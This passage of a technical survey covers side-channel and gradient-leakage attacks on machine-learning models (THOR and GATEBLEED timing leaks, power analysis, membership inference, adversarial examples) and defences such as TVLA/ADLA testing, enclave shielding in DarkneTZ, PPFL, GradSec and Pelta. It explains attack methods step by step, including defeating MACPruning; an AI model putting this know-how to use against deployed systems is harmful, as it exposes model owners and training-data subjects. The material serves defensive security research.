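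Some information about a model's weights leaks through timing alone. Recent Intel Xeon server processors contain Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit for multiplying matrices. Dizani and colleagues found that 1,000 AMX multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles when the operands contained no zeros and 38,700 when they contained only zeros. Their attack, THOR, uses this difference to find which weights are zero. The attacker needs no special privileges, only the ability to send inputs to the model and time the responses.

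The attacker sends inputs in pairs. The first is a random input in which some entries are zero, and the second is its inverse, in which those entries are non-zero and the others are zero. A non-zero entry slows the calculation only if its weight is also non-zero, because otherwise the product is zero. The attacker keeps the slower input of each pair and counts how often each entry was non-zero. An entry with a zero weight is non-zero in about half of the slower inputs, and an entry with any other weight is non-zero more often. In a test on a single-layer network, THOR found all the zeros among 64 weights in 50 minutes, but it does not reveal the values of the other weights.

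### Inputs

The same multiplication reveals the input if the attacker already knows the weights. The attacker often cannot repeat the measurement, since a hospital, for example, will not run one patient's record thousands of times. Batina and colleagues needed only one trace. A fully connected layer multiplies each input by the weights of many neurons, so they cut the trace into pieces, one per multiplication, and ran the correlation analysis on the pieces. They needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably. Several other attacks in the survey by Horváth and colleagues recovered only the silhouette of an image.

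### Output scores and input gradients

Approximate weights are often enough to compute a useful input gradient. In the earlier one-weight example, an attacker who measured the weight as 2.99 instead of 3 would get an input gradient of 2.93 instead of 3, which still shows which way to change the input.

An attacker without the weights can estimate the input gradient by making small changes to the input, but needs the model's scores to do so. Many products return only the winning label, which such small changes rarely affect. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, used electromagnetic emissions to read the hidden scores. They targeted the softmax function, which most classifiers use as their last step, so the attacker does not need to know the rest of the architecture.

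Their target was an image classifier for handwritten digits, with 8-bit weights, on an Arm Cortex-M7 microcontroller. It produced ten scores, or logits, one for each digit. The attacker first studied a copy of the device running the same software library, using 1.9 million traces for each score. They could then read the scores on the target and estimate the gradient with respect to each pixel xᵢ:

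∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is a quantity computed from the scores, h is a small step and eᵢ changes only pixel i. Coqueret and colleagues used these estimates to produce adversarial examples. Their experiment shows that someone near the device can estimate the input gradient even when the scores are withheld.

The attack is slow because a full gradient estimate for the 784-pixel digit images requires 1,568 different inputs, and the attacker must run each one as many times as it takes to read the scores. Eight-bit arithmetic can also round the original and the changed input to the same value, which makes the estimated gradient zero even if the true one is not.

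### Membership and internal decisions

Kalyanapu and colleagues found a second leak in AMX. The processor saves power by switching off parts of the unit when it is idle. Switching them on again takes time, so one multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit was in use recently and up to 20,000 after a long pause. A program on the same processor core can time its own multiplication to find out whether the victim has just used AMX. Their attack, GATEBLEED, applies this to models that do different amounts of work for different inputs.

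An early-exit network, for example, stops after a few layers if it is confident of its answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early stop suggests that the input was in that data. The attack distinguished training examples from other inputs with 99.7% accuracy on an early-exit convolutional network and 81% on an early-exit Transformer, without using the models' answers or scores.

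The 81% figure can be misleading when members are rare. The attack recognised 78% of members but wrongly flagged 16% of non-members. If 10 of 1,000 records were in the training data, it would flag about 8 records correctly and 158 wrongly.

GATEBLEED also identified which part of a mixture-of-experts model handled an input, with 100% accuracy. Such models send each input to only some of their subnetworks, called experts. A network that performs the same operations for every input would not produce this timing signal. Running a vulnerable model in an SGX enclave does not remove the signal.

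### Parameter gradients during training

Nearly all the evidence comes from inference. Horváth and colleagues list 27 physical attacks, all aimed at the architecture, weights or inference inputs of a deployed model. Neither these attacks nor the later ones on AMX and floating-point weights show that an attacker can read parameter gradients directly from power, emissions or timing during training.

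Training is harder to attack than inference because correlation analysis needs a secret that stays the same over many runs. Weights stay fixed during inference, but during training the weights, activations and error terms change with every batch, so the attacker may get only one trace of each gradient computation.

The one-trace attack on inputs suggests a possible way around this. Backpropagation multiplies each entry of the error term δ by many weights, just as inference multiplies each input by many weights. An attacker who knows the weights, as a federated client does, and can measure another client's device might recover δ from one trace. The forward pass might reveal the layer's input in the same way, and δ and the input together give the gradient. Such an attack would be most plausible on a simple chip that processes one example at a time, but it is a conjecture based on the arithmetic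 that inference and backpropagation share.

Estimating a gradient from the difference between weights measured before and after a training step requires high precision. If each measurement may be off by 0.01, the difference may be off by 0.02. Dividing by a learning rate of 0.01 turns this into a possible error of 2 in the gradient, which could easily exceed the gradient itself. Recovering the weights exactly would avoid the problem, but the device would have to run the model hundreds of times between updates to provide enough traces.

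### Testing for leakage statistically

An evaluator cannot try every possible attack, so testing often begins with a simpler question: do the measurements depend on the secret data at all? The standard method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). The evaluator records two groups of traces, for example one with a fixed input and one with random inputs, and keeps everything else the same. At each moment in the traces, they compare the groups' averages with Welch's t-test:

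t = (X̄ − Ȳ) / √(Sₓ²/n + Sᵧ²/n)

Here X̄ and Ȳ are the two averages, Sₓ² and Sᵧ² are the variances, and n is the number of traces in each group. A value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. If there were no leak, chance alone would produce such a value about seven times in a million.

The result depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the averages differ by 0.05 and both variances are 1. With 10,000 traces per group, t is 3.5 and the device passes, but with 25,000, t is 5.6 and it fails. A pass therefore means little unless the number of traces is reported.

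TVLA can also miss leaks that do not change the average. If one group's measurements are always 5 and the other's are 4 half the time and 6 the other half, the averages are equal but the groups are easy to tell apart. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) propose Anderson–Darling Leakage Assessment (ADLA), which compares the whole distributions. They set its threshold at 11.18 to match TVLA's nominal false-alarm rate.

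They tested both methods on a microcontroller computing one neuron with 784 inputs in random order. In one comparison with 25,000 traces per group, TVLA found no leak, while ADLA crossed its threshold at three moments. These crossings alone are modest evidence of a leak, because the test covered 108,300 moments and chance would produce about 0.7 crossings on average if the moments were independent. An attack gave stronger evidence by combining the readings at two moments selected with ADLA. With up to 50,000 traces, it recovered the weight's exponent byte, which gives the weight's magnitude to within a factor of two. The attack did not find the correct value when it used moments selected with TVLA.

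Someone testing a training system could adapt the same method to gradients. They would reset the model to the same weights before each run, train on a fixed example in one group of runs and on random examples in the other, and compare the traces from the backward pass. A difference would show that the backward pass leaks something about the training data, but not that an attacker could reconstruct it. Finding no difference would not prove the device is safe.

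### What countermeasures achieve

Shuffling performs a layer's multiplications in a new random order on each run. With 784 multiplications, a given weight is used at a particular moment in only one run out of 784 on average. Most traces therefore contain no information about that weight at that moment, and an attacker needs more of them. The values still leak, and Mikulec and colleagues recovered the exponent byte despite this protection.

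Value masking hides the values themselves by computing on random shares. In the earlier example, 7 is stored as 200 and 63. To multiply it by 3, the program multiplies each share separately and gets 88 and 189, which add up to 21 modulo 256, the correct answer. An attacker must combine information about both shares to recover the value. Activation functions are harder to mask because ReLU depends on the sign of the whole number, which neither share reveals. Batina and colleagues note that masking has formal security proofs but warn that it may slow the network substantially. Mikulec and colleagues describe demonstrations on networks with integer weights, whereas training commonly uses floating-point numbers.

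Timing leaks require different fixes. Constant-time activation functions would hide the timing differences that Batina and colleagues used. For AMX, Dizani and colleagues propose keeping the unit on, which increased power use by 2.6–12.3% in their tests. Kalyanapu and colleagues prefer to switch it off whenever the processor changes programs, with an overhead of 2–12%. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 against the most serious forms of GATEBLEED.

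An approach with less overhead, MACPruning, randomly skips some calculations. It always processes the pixels that matter most to the model's accuracy and skips each of the others with a set probability. The traces then no longer line up, and the attacker does not know which products went into the running total. Its designers calculated that the number of traces an attacker needs would grow exponentially.

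In January 2026, Casalino and colleagues showed how to undo this protection. Important, processed and skipped pixels each leave a recognisable pattern in the power trace. The attacker labels every calculation by its pattern, then extracts the important ones and joins them so that the traces line up again. The attacker also removes the skipped pixels from the inputs used to predict the running total, then runs ordinary correlation analysis.

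Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version of the MACPruning protection because its designers had not released theirs. They tested it on a small network with five neurons in its first layer, using 50,000 traces. With the protection on, ordinary correlation analysis recovered 3 of 25 important weights, while the new method recovered 24. The new method also recovered all ten less important weights in the test, because the chip still leaked information about them during the next calculation. At each step, the experimenters assumed that the attacker already had all the earlier weights right. They argue that removing the visible branches from the program would not help, because the program would still never skip the important pixels.

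### From small devices to data centres

The most complete attacks involve small chips and small networks. The largest network that Batina and colleagues describe in detail had three hidden layers with 6, 5 and 5 neurons, and Fillo and colleagues recovered a single weight. The BarraCUDA attack reached only the first layers of a practical image model. At six minutes per weight, one analysis machine would need more than 11 years for a million weights and about 90,000 years for the eight billion weights of a medium-sized language model. The work can be divided among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues believe that a well-funded company or state could extract the whole image model.

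The researchers did not test data-centre GPUs, which have many more processing units working at once. They suggest that an attacker could use several probes to record different parts of such a chip, at greater cost. The attacker would also need physical access, which is easier to get for a camera or drone than for a server in a guarded building. A data centre's own staff may have that access.

The AMX attacks already work on server processors and need no physical access, but they reveal much less. THOR extracts about 77 bits per hour, each showing only whether a weight is zero, and GATEBLEED reveals which path an input took through the model. Neither gives an attacker enough weights to compute the gradients of a large model.

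## Choosing which layers to train inside a client's enclave

A phone that computes gradients in TrustZone has very little secure memory. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) used a development board with 16 MB, of which their program could use 14 MB. On a board with 5 MB, an output layer for 1,000 classes took up 4 MB. Manufacturers could reserve more, but Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021) warn in *PPFL* that enlarging the enclave gives attackers more to target.

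Training a layer also takes more memory than storing its weights. The last layer of LeNet-5, the five-layer image model, has 76,800 weights, which occupy about 0.31 MB at four bytes each. Ait Messaoud and colleagues measured 0.70 MB for this layer during training. The extra memory holds the gradient and the values computed from each batch.

Designers therefore shield some layers and run the others in the normal world, depending on which attack they want to stop. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, a 2022 survey by Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, ranks data reconstruction as the most severe privacy attack, followed by property inference, with membership inference the mildest. Early layers respond to general features such as edges, which help an attacker rebuild an image. Later layers are more specific to the task and reveal more about which examples the model was trained on.

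### What has to stay inside

For each shielded layer k, Ait Messaoud and colleagues keep four values in the enclave, along with the operations that use them. Each value would help an attacker if it stayed in ordinary memory.

| Value left outside | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights Wₖ | Subtract successive versions to get the gradient |
| Layer input Aₖ₋₁ | Multiply it by the error term, if they can find or compute that too; in the first layer, the input is the training data |
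| Pre-activation Zₖ | Compute fₖ′(Zₖ) and combine it with the next layer's weights and error term to get δₖ |
| Error term δₖ | Multiply it by the layer input to get the gradient |

In the last layer, Zₖ also gives the model's prediction and, with the correct answer, the error term.

Keeping all four values secret is difficult because a shielded layer has to exchange data with its neighbours. For example, suppose a network has three layers with one weight each, and only the second is shielded. The first layer outputs 2, which the normal world passes into the enclave. The hidden weight is 3, so the second layer outputs 6, which the enclave passes back out. The third weight is 0.5, so the prediction is 3. If the correct answer is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the last error term is 1.

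An attacker in the normal world can now work out the hidden gradient without looking inside the enclave. They multiply the last error term by the third weight and get 0.5. The second layer uses ReLU and its output is positive, so its derivative is 1 and its error term is also 0.5. Multiplying this by the layer's input, 2, gives the exact gradient, 1. The attacker can also find the hidden weight by dividing the layer's output, 6, by its input, and with enough examples they could solve for the weights of a larger layer in the same way.

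This follows from the backpropagation formulas and applies to any single shielded layer between two exposed ones if the layer's output reveals the derivative of its activation function. ReLU and sigmoid outputs both do. Pooling inside the enclave would hide some of the information, because it keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

A shielded block that includes the network's first or last layer avoids the problem. At the output end, the enclave can withhold the prediction, which the attacker needs to compute the last error term. At the input end, the enclave can keep the training data out of ordinary memory.

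### Shielding the last layers

DarkneTZ puts a model's final layers into TrustZone to protect the people whose data a company used to train the model. The company has already installed the model on customers' devices, and the attacker may be the device's owner or malware that controls the operating system.

The normal world runs the early layers and passes their output through shared memory to the enclave, which completes the prediction. If the device is fine-tuning the model, the normal world also supplies the correct label. The enclave then computes the loss, updates its own layers and passes the error back so that the normal world can update the early layers.

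Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ on models trained to classify CIFAR-100. Their membership-inference attack used everything visible outside the enclave, including activations and gradients. They measured the attack's precision, which is the share of the examples it flagged that were training data. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | Precision without shielding | Precision with DarkneTZ |
|---|---|---|
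| AlexNet | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| VGG-7 | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ResNet with 110 layers | 88.3% | 50.6% |

Shielding the output layer alone made the attack perform close to guessing, whereas shielding early layers made little difference. Shielding the output layer did not measurably increase processor time during training, but shielding as many layers as the secure memory could hold increased it by about 10%.

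These models were easy targets because they had memorised much of their training data. AlexNet classified 97.0% of its training images correctly but only 43.9% of new ones. On another data set, where this gap was smaller, the attack on AlexNet was only 56.7% precise, even without shielding.

DarkneTZ has high overhead when a designer wants to protect layers that are far apart. According to Ait Messaoud and colleagues, stopping both image reconstruction and membership inference on LeNet-5 requires shielding layers 2 and 5. DarkneTZ can shield both only by shielding layers 3 and 4 as well.

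### Training one layer at a time

PPFL fits every layer in the enclave by training the layers one at a time. For each layer, the server selects clients with enough secure memory and sends them the layer's encrypted weights. Each client attaches a small temporary classifier to the layer and trains both inside its enclave. It then encrypts the trained weights and sends them to an SGX enclave on the server, which averages them. After enough rounds, the server publishes the finished layer, and the clients move on to the next one.

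Finished layers no longer change, so clients can run them in the normal world. The enclave receives their output but does not need to send any error back. An attacker sees each layer's final weights but not the series of intermediate versions that would reveal its gradients.

Mo and colleagues tested this on AlexNet and on VGG9, a nine-layer image model. Reconstructed images became pure noise, and the AUC of property inference fell from 0.93 and 0.86 to about 0.5. The precision of membership inference fell from 87% and 77% to 51%, as long as the last layer stayed in the enclave after training.

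The main drawback is that training takes longer, because the device has to run the finished layers again whenever it trains a new one. Training all the layers for one round each took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary round for LeNet, 3.8 times as long for AlexNet and 7.6 times as long for VGG9. However, some models needed fewer rounds. AlexNet matched the accuracy of 150 ordinary rounds after 97 rounds of PPFL, before all its layers had been trained.

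Accuracy was lower when clients had very different data. VGG9 reached 75% when each client had all ten image classes, but 38% when each had just two. Training two layers together improved accuracy and took fewer rounds, but required more secure memory.

### Separate layers and a moving window

GradSec, designed by Ait Messaoud and colleagues, extends DarkneTZ with a static and a dynamic mode. The static mode can shield two separate blocks of layers. The dynamic mode shields a small window of neighbouring layers and moves it between rounds. The server sets how often the window occupies each position.

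Most of their tests measure the attack by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold. AUC equals the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 removes less than a quarter of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

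The next table gives the results for LeNet-5. The last column shows how much of the attack's advantage over guessing remained. Ait Messaoud and colleagues measured time and memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer.

| Attack | Shielded layers | Result | Extra training time | Secure memory | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Layer 2 | Only a blurred image | 20% | 0.57 MB | Not measured by AUC |
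| Membership inference | Layer 5 (the last) | AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 | 212% | 0.70 MB | 78% |
| Property inference | Layers 2–5 | AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.85 | 266% | 1.84 MB | 71% |
| Property inference | Moving window of two layers | AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.78 | About 58% | 1.69 MB at most | 57% |

Shielding layers 2 and 5 together, to protect against both image reconstruction and membership inference, took 235% more time. Compared with using DarkneTZ to shield layers 2 to 5, this reduced secure memory use by 30% but total time by only about 8%.

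Almost all of the 212% extra time for the last layer came from reserving secure memory before training began, which took 4.7 of the round's 6.9 seconds. The training itself took 2.23 seconds, compared with 2.21 without an enclave. A device that trained for longer in each round would spend a smaller share of its time reserving memory. Ait Messaoud and colleagues give the extra time for the moving window as 53% in one place and 58.3% in another, but the times they list support the higher figure.

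On AlexNet, shielding the three fully connected layers reduced the AUC of membership inference from 0.79 to 0.59, which leaves about 31% of the attacker's advantage. Shielding only the first of the three takes less memory and gave an AUC of 0.56, but against an attacker who used only the other two fully connected layers. A sensible attacker would use the convolutional layers, which were still exposed and had given 0.59, so the lower figure doesn't show that shielding one layer protects better.

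DarkneTZ's near-perfect result for the last layer therefore does not hold for every model. GradSec's AlexNet has three fully connected layers where DarkneTZ's has one, and LeNet-5 differs from both. The measures also differ, since precision is calculated at one decision threshold and AUC across all of them.

### Attackers who adapt to missing layers

Ait Messaoud and colleagues ran the GradSec attacks in ordinary software, not against a working enclave, and simulated shielding by deleting the columns of gradient data that belonged to shielded layers. The PPFL privacy tests were also simulations. Both sets of results assume a perfect enclave, so they leave out side channels.

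Deleting the columns also assumes that an attacker cannot calculate the missing gradients from the exposed layers. This assumption is doubtful for GradSec's defence against image reconstruction, which shields layer 2 of LeNet-5 and leaves layers 1 and 3 exposed. The network has no pooling, so the calculation in the three-layer example should work on it.

The moving window has a different weakness. In its best configuration, it covered layers 3 and 4 in 60% of rounds and the last layer in only 10%. The attack used a single classifier for all rounds and replaced missing gradients with average values. A real attacker can see which layers are missing and could train a separate classifier for each window position. When Ait Messaoud and colleagues shielded layers 3 and 4 permanently, property inference still achieved an AUC of 0.99. An attacker who concentrated on rounds when the window covered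 those layers might do nearly as well, though with fewer rounds to learn from. The reported AUC of 0.78 may therefore be due more to the single classifier handling missing gradients badly than to the window hiding information.

The attacker could also compare a layer's weights before the window covers it and after the window moves on. The difference is the sum of all the changes made in between. This sum is less precise than the change from a single round but could still reveal a property that many batches share.

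In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested an attack that approximates the layers hidden in the enclave. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture and replaces its layers with any exposed layers from the protected model. The attacker then sends inputs to the protected model and trains the copy on the labels it returns, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. Finally, the attacker uses the copy's confidence scores to infer whether a given example was in the protected model's training data. The table shows the attack's accuracy on models trained on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 50%.

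| Model | Nothing shielded | Last layer shielded, as in DarkneTZ | Whole model shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.3% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| ResNet18 | 82.8% | 81.1% | 50.0% |
| VGG16 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 50.0% |

For ResNet18, shielding the last layer gave almost no protection. Across all the models and data sets in the main test, attack accuracy against DarkneTZ ranged from 52.8% to 81.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the leak to the owner training the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide, since by then every layer contains some private information.

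The same study also looked for the smallest number of final layers that could be shielded to protect AlexNet as well as shielding the whole network would. Against an attacker trying to copy the model, two of the four data sets required shielding the entire network, while the other two required shielding only 39% of its arithmetic. Because the result varied between data sets, a designer would have to find the right number of layers by testing their own model and data.

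These experiments used finished models, so they do not show how well the same attacker would do during federated training. Federated clients would have a further advantage because they see many versions of the exposed layers.

Evidence on reconstructing training data from partial gradients is mixed. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (2021) reports that the image attacks of the time failed when given only one layer's gradient, so its tests used at least two neighbouring layers. Language models seem to be more exposed. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Li, Xu and Dras, 2024) adapts gradient matching to compare only the gradients an attacker can see, and tests it on BERT, a language model with 12 Transformer layers, using one sentence at a time.

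The gradient of a single layer, with 6.47% of the model's parameters, was enough to recover text. Gradients from layers 6 to 9 worked about as well as the whole gradient. In a few cases, the gradient of a single weight matrix, with 0.54% of the parameters, also worked about as well. Hiding the first two layers would deprive *DAGER* of the gradients it uses but would not stop this attack.

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the model's weights, whereas GradSec and PPFL hide the weights of shielded layers too. That makes gradient matching harder, because the attacker cannot run the complete model to test a guess. Hiding the weights helps less when clients fine-tune a public language model, because anyone can get the original weights, and these are still close to the hidden ones in the first rounds.

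### Training data and updates outside the enclave

Client-side shielding can protect the device's owner from malware or protect other participants from the device's owner. PPFL and DarkneTZ are mainly meant to protect other participants. A client's own photographs can therefore stay in ordinary memory, since the attacker is looking for information about other people.

A design that protects the owner must also hide the photographs, and GradSec's secure storage does this only between training sessions. During training, the images have to reach layer 1, so if GradSec shields only layer 2, they are unencrypted in the normal world, where malware can copy them.

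To close this gap, the enclave would have to decrypt the images itself and run at least the first layer. Shielding layers 1 and 2 of LeNet-5 took 39% more time and 1.69 MB of memory, which the boards in these tests can handle. One layer may not be enough, because Mo and colleagues note that the output of an early layer can reveal much about an image. Encrypting a training copy also does not protect the originals in the phone's photo gallery.

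The update also needs protection once it leaves the phone. PPFL encrypts it for the server's enclave, and Ait Messaoud and colleagues assume the server uses an enclave or secure aggregation.

Protection against other participants also depends on every client's enclave staying secure. All clients receive the same weights for the shielded layers, so an attacker who breaks into the enclave on their own phone learns the weights hidden in everyone else's enclaves. GradSec therefore excludes devices without a TEE. Ait Messaoud and colleagues leave groups that mix devices with and without TEEs to future work.

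### Larger models and language models

DarkneTZ, PPFL and GradSec date from 2020 to 2022 and were tested on small image models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) explains that computing gradients on users' devices limited the size of the models Google could train. Google's new system does most of the computation on servers, in TEEs based on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. A server has enough protected memory that choosing layers matters much less, but users then have to trust an enclave in a data centre with information that used to stay on their phones.

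*Trustformer* (2025) keeps training on the clients and reduces what they send. Each client sorts the weights of every trainable layer into clusters and sends only the average of each cluster, sealed with SGX. The server averages these values across clients. Each client then shifts all the weights in a cluster by the difference between the global average and its own average. The design relies on SGX, so it suits organisations with their own Intel servers better than people with phones.

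LoRA fine-tuning adds tables that are small enough to suit a small enclave, but protecting only those tables would not hide the gradients if the original layers run in the normal world. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights has about a million entries, while a typical LoRA addition to it might have 16,384 and take up less than 0.1 MB. The gradients of both depend on the same layer input and error term. When the original layers run in the normal world, these two values pass through ordinary memory, and an attacker can multiply them to get the gradient of the full table. The enclave would still hide the trained weights from casual inspection.

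Hiding the gradients would mean protecting the whole computation, which for a large language model requires a server. A confidential virtual machine can provide this protection, although *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses one for inference rather than training. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and Hu, 2026) fine-tunes LoRA tables without an enclave, using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on secret shares of the data. It runs all of backpropagation this way, whereas earlier protocols revealed intermediate results to the data's owner at every step.

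On four tasks with few training examples, VeilTune came close to the accuracy of ordinary training with RoBERTa-large, a language model related to BERT. It was 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average than the best previous secure method. On one of the tasks, it ran 3.5 times as fast as that method and 26 times as fast as fine-tuning all the weights under multi-party computation. These speed-ups are relative to other cryptographic methods, not to training in an enclave or without protection.

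## Hiding input gradients to hinder adversarial examples

Pelta, the TrustZone design by Queyrut and colleagues, hides the input gradient, unlike DarkneTZ, PPFL and GradSec. The attacker is a federated client who looks for images that fool their own copy of the model, since those images will probably fool everyone else's copy too.

### From a gradient to an altered image

The input gradient has one entry for each pixel, or three in a colour image. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it would. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

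x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, y is the correct label, and sign turns each entry into +1 or −1. For example, an image might have two pixels with values (0.40, 0.60), where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the gradient is (0.8, −1.1) and ε is 0.1, FGSM brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which gives (0.50, 0.50). The loss rises by about 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.19. The attacker needs only the sign of each gradient entry, because its size does not affect the step.

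FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, which holds only for very small changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and P pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. With α = 0.04 and unchanged signs, the two-pixel image moves to (0.44, 0.56) and then (0.48, 0.52). The third step would give (0.52, 0.48), which P pulls back to (0.50, 0.50). In a real network the signs change between steps, and PGD can change direction with them. Queyrut and colleagues print the formula with the gradient taken at the original image at every step, which would make all the steps identical. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the usual form in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*.

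PGD's extra steps make it much more effective than FGSM. An unshielded ViT-L/16, a large Transformer for images, correctly classified 57.2% of CIFAR-10 test images under FGSM and 1.2% under PGD. Queyrut and colleagues also used three more refined attacks. The momentum iterative method (MIM) keeps part of the direction of previous steps, Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its own step size, and the Carlini and Wagner attack searches for a small change that makes the model confidently misclassify the image.

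### How Pelta breaks the chain rule

All of these attacks require the input gradient, which backpropagation computes by propagating the error term back through the first layer: ∂L/∂X = W₁ᵀ δ₁. Pelta puts the model's first operations in the enclave. An attacker in the normal world can still compute the error term as far back as the first exposed layer, but lacks the derivatives needed to propagate it back to the pixels.

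The algorithm treats the model as a graph of operations and works backwards:

1. The defender chooses the deepest operation to hide.
2. The enclave stores that operation's output.
3. The algorithm finds the values that went into the operation, including its weights and biases, and hides them in the same way.
4. If one of those values is the image itself, the enclave also stores the derivative of the operation with respect to the image.
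5. The process repeats until it reaches the image along every path.

A device that only makes predictions may never compute derivatives, in which case step 4 does not apply. The weights must still stay hidden, because the derivative of Wx with respect to x is W.

Hiding a middle layer would not work, because the exposed layers before it need a correct error term to train, and the enclave must supply it. In the earlier three-layer example, the hidden weight was 3 and its error term was 0.5, so the enclave would pass back 1.5. The attacker multiplies 1.5 by the first layer's weight to get the input gradient. DarkneTZ has the same problem when a device trains the model, since its enclave sends the error from the last layers back to the early ones.

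A first layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what the attacker loses under Pelta. Let the hidden weights be W = [[2, −1], [1, 3]] and the visible error term δ = (0.5, −0.2). The true input gradient is

Wᵀδ = (2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2), −1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2)) = (0.8, −1.1)

which is the gradient in the two-pixel example. An attacker without W has to put some other matrix in its place. The last column of the table gives the approximate change in the loss when each pixel moves by 0.1.

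| Matrix the attacker uses | Resulting gradient | Direction of the step | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: [[2, −1], [1, 3]] | (0.8, −1.1) | Brighten, darken | +0.19 |
| Slightly wrong: [[1.8, −0.9], [1.2, 2.7]] | (0.66, −0.99) | Brighten, darken | +0.19 |
| Random: [[−1, 0.5], [2, 3]] | (−0.9, −0.35) | Darken, darken | +0.03 |

The slightly wrong matrix produces the same altered image as the correct one. The random matrix gets one pixel right and one wrong, and its small increase in loss is luck, because reversing all its signs would lower the loss by 0.03. Pelta's protection therefore depends on how good a replacement the attacker can find.

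How much Pelta hides depends on the model's architecture. In a vision Transformer (ViT), it shields the steps that cut the image into square patches, multiply each patch by the same table of weights and add learned numbers that mark the patch's position. In Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional, it shields the first convolution and the padding after it. In ResNets, an older convolutional family, it shields the first convolution, a normalisation step and a ReLU.

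Queyrut and colleagues estimated the shield's memory use by adding up the weights, activations and gradients inside it. The shield needs 15.16 MB for ViT-L/16, 11.97 MB for the smaller ViT-B/16, and 0.07 and 0.32 MB for the two BiT models. Shielding ViT-L/16 and either BiT model together takes less than 16 MB, which is within the 30 MB that Queyrut and colleagues give as TrustZone's upper limit. The DarkneTZ board had only 14 MB available, so it could not have held the ViT-L/16 shield.

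### Results against an attacker who guesses

Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on 1,000 images from each of three data sets. The model classified all of these images correctly before the attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classified correctly afterwards. On the two CIFAR sets, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, the limit was twice as high. PGD took 20 steps.

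| Data set | Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, Pelta | APGD, no shield | APGD, Pelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/16 | 1.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
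| ImageNet | BiT-M-R152x4 | 0.0% | 87.1% | 0.0% | 67.1% |

Shielding protected the convolutional models much less than the Transformers. APGD still fooled the shielded BiT on 42.7% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas random noise fooled it on about 1%, so the exposed error term was useful to the attacker. Queyrut and colleagues explain that in a BiT model this error term keeps the layout of the image, and an attacker can stretch it back to full size. They suggest shielding a larger part of such models.

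They also tested a pair of models, ViT-L/16 and BiT, choosing one at random for each image. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack, which combines the gradients of both, cut the pair's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.2%. Shielding both models raised it to 98.8%. When only the ViT was shielded, its accuracy was 99.2%, but the BiT's fell to 0.3% because the attack then targeted only the unshielded model.

In all these tests, Queyrut and colleagues simulated an enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attack program, instead of using a real one. Their published code is written entirely in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and they ran their defences on an A100, a data-centre GPU. They argue from other people's measurements that switching in and out of TrustZone takes milliseconds at most, but they leave the effect on training speed to future work. They also treat side channels as out of scope.

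The attacker in these tests was also weak. It replaced the hidden layer with an upsampling step that started from random values and enlarged the visible error term to the size of the image. Nobody trained this step to resemble the hidden layer, so the attacker was close to the one in the random row of the two-pixel table.

### Gradient masking and the approximate backward pass

Security researchers distrusted such defences long before Pelta. Papernot and colleagues named the category "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained a substitute model on the target's answers and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. These examples fooled a gradient-masked target up to 71.25% of the time, because masking had removed only the easiest way to find the target's mistakes. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) later used trained substitutes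 to attack two defences that obscure gradients. The attack required no knowledge of how the defences worked.

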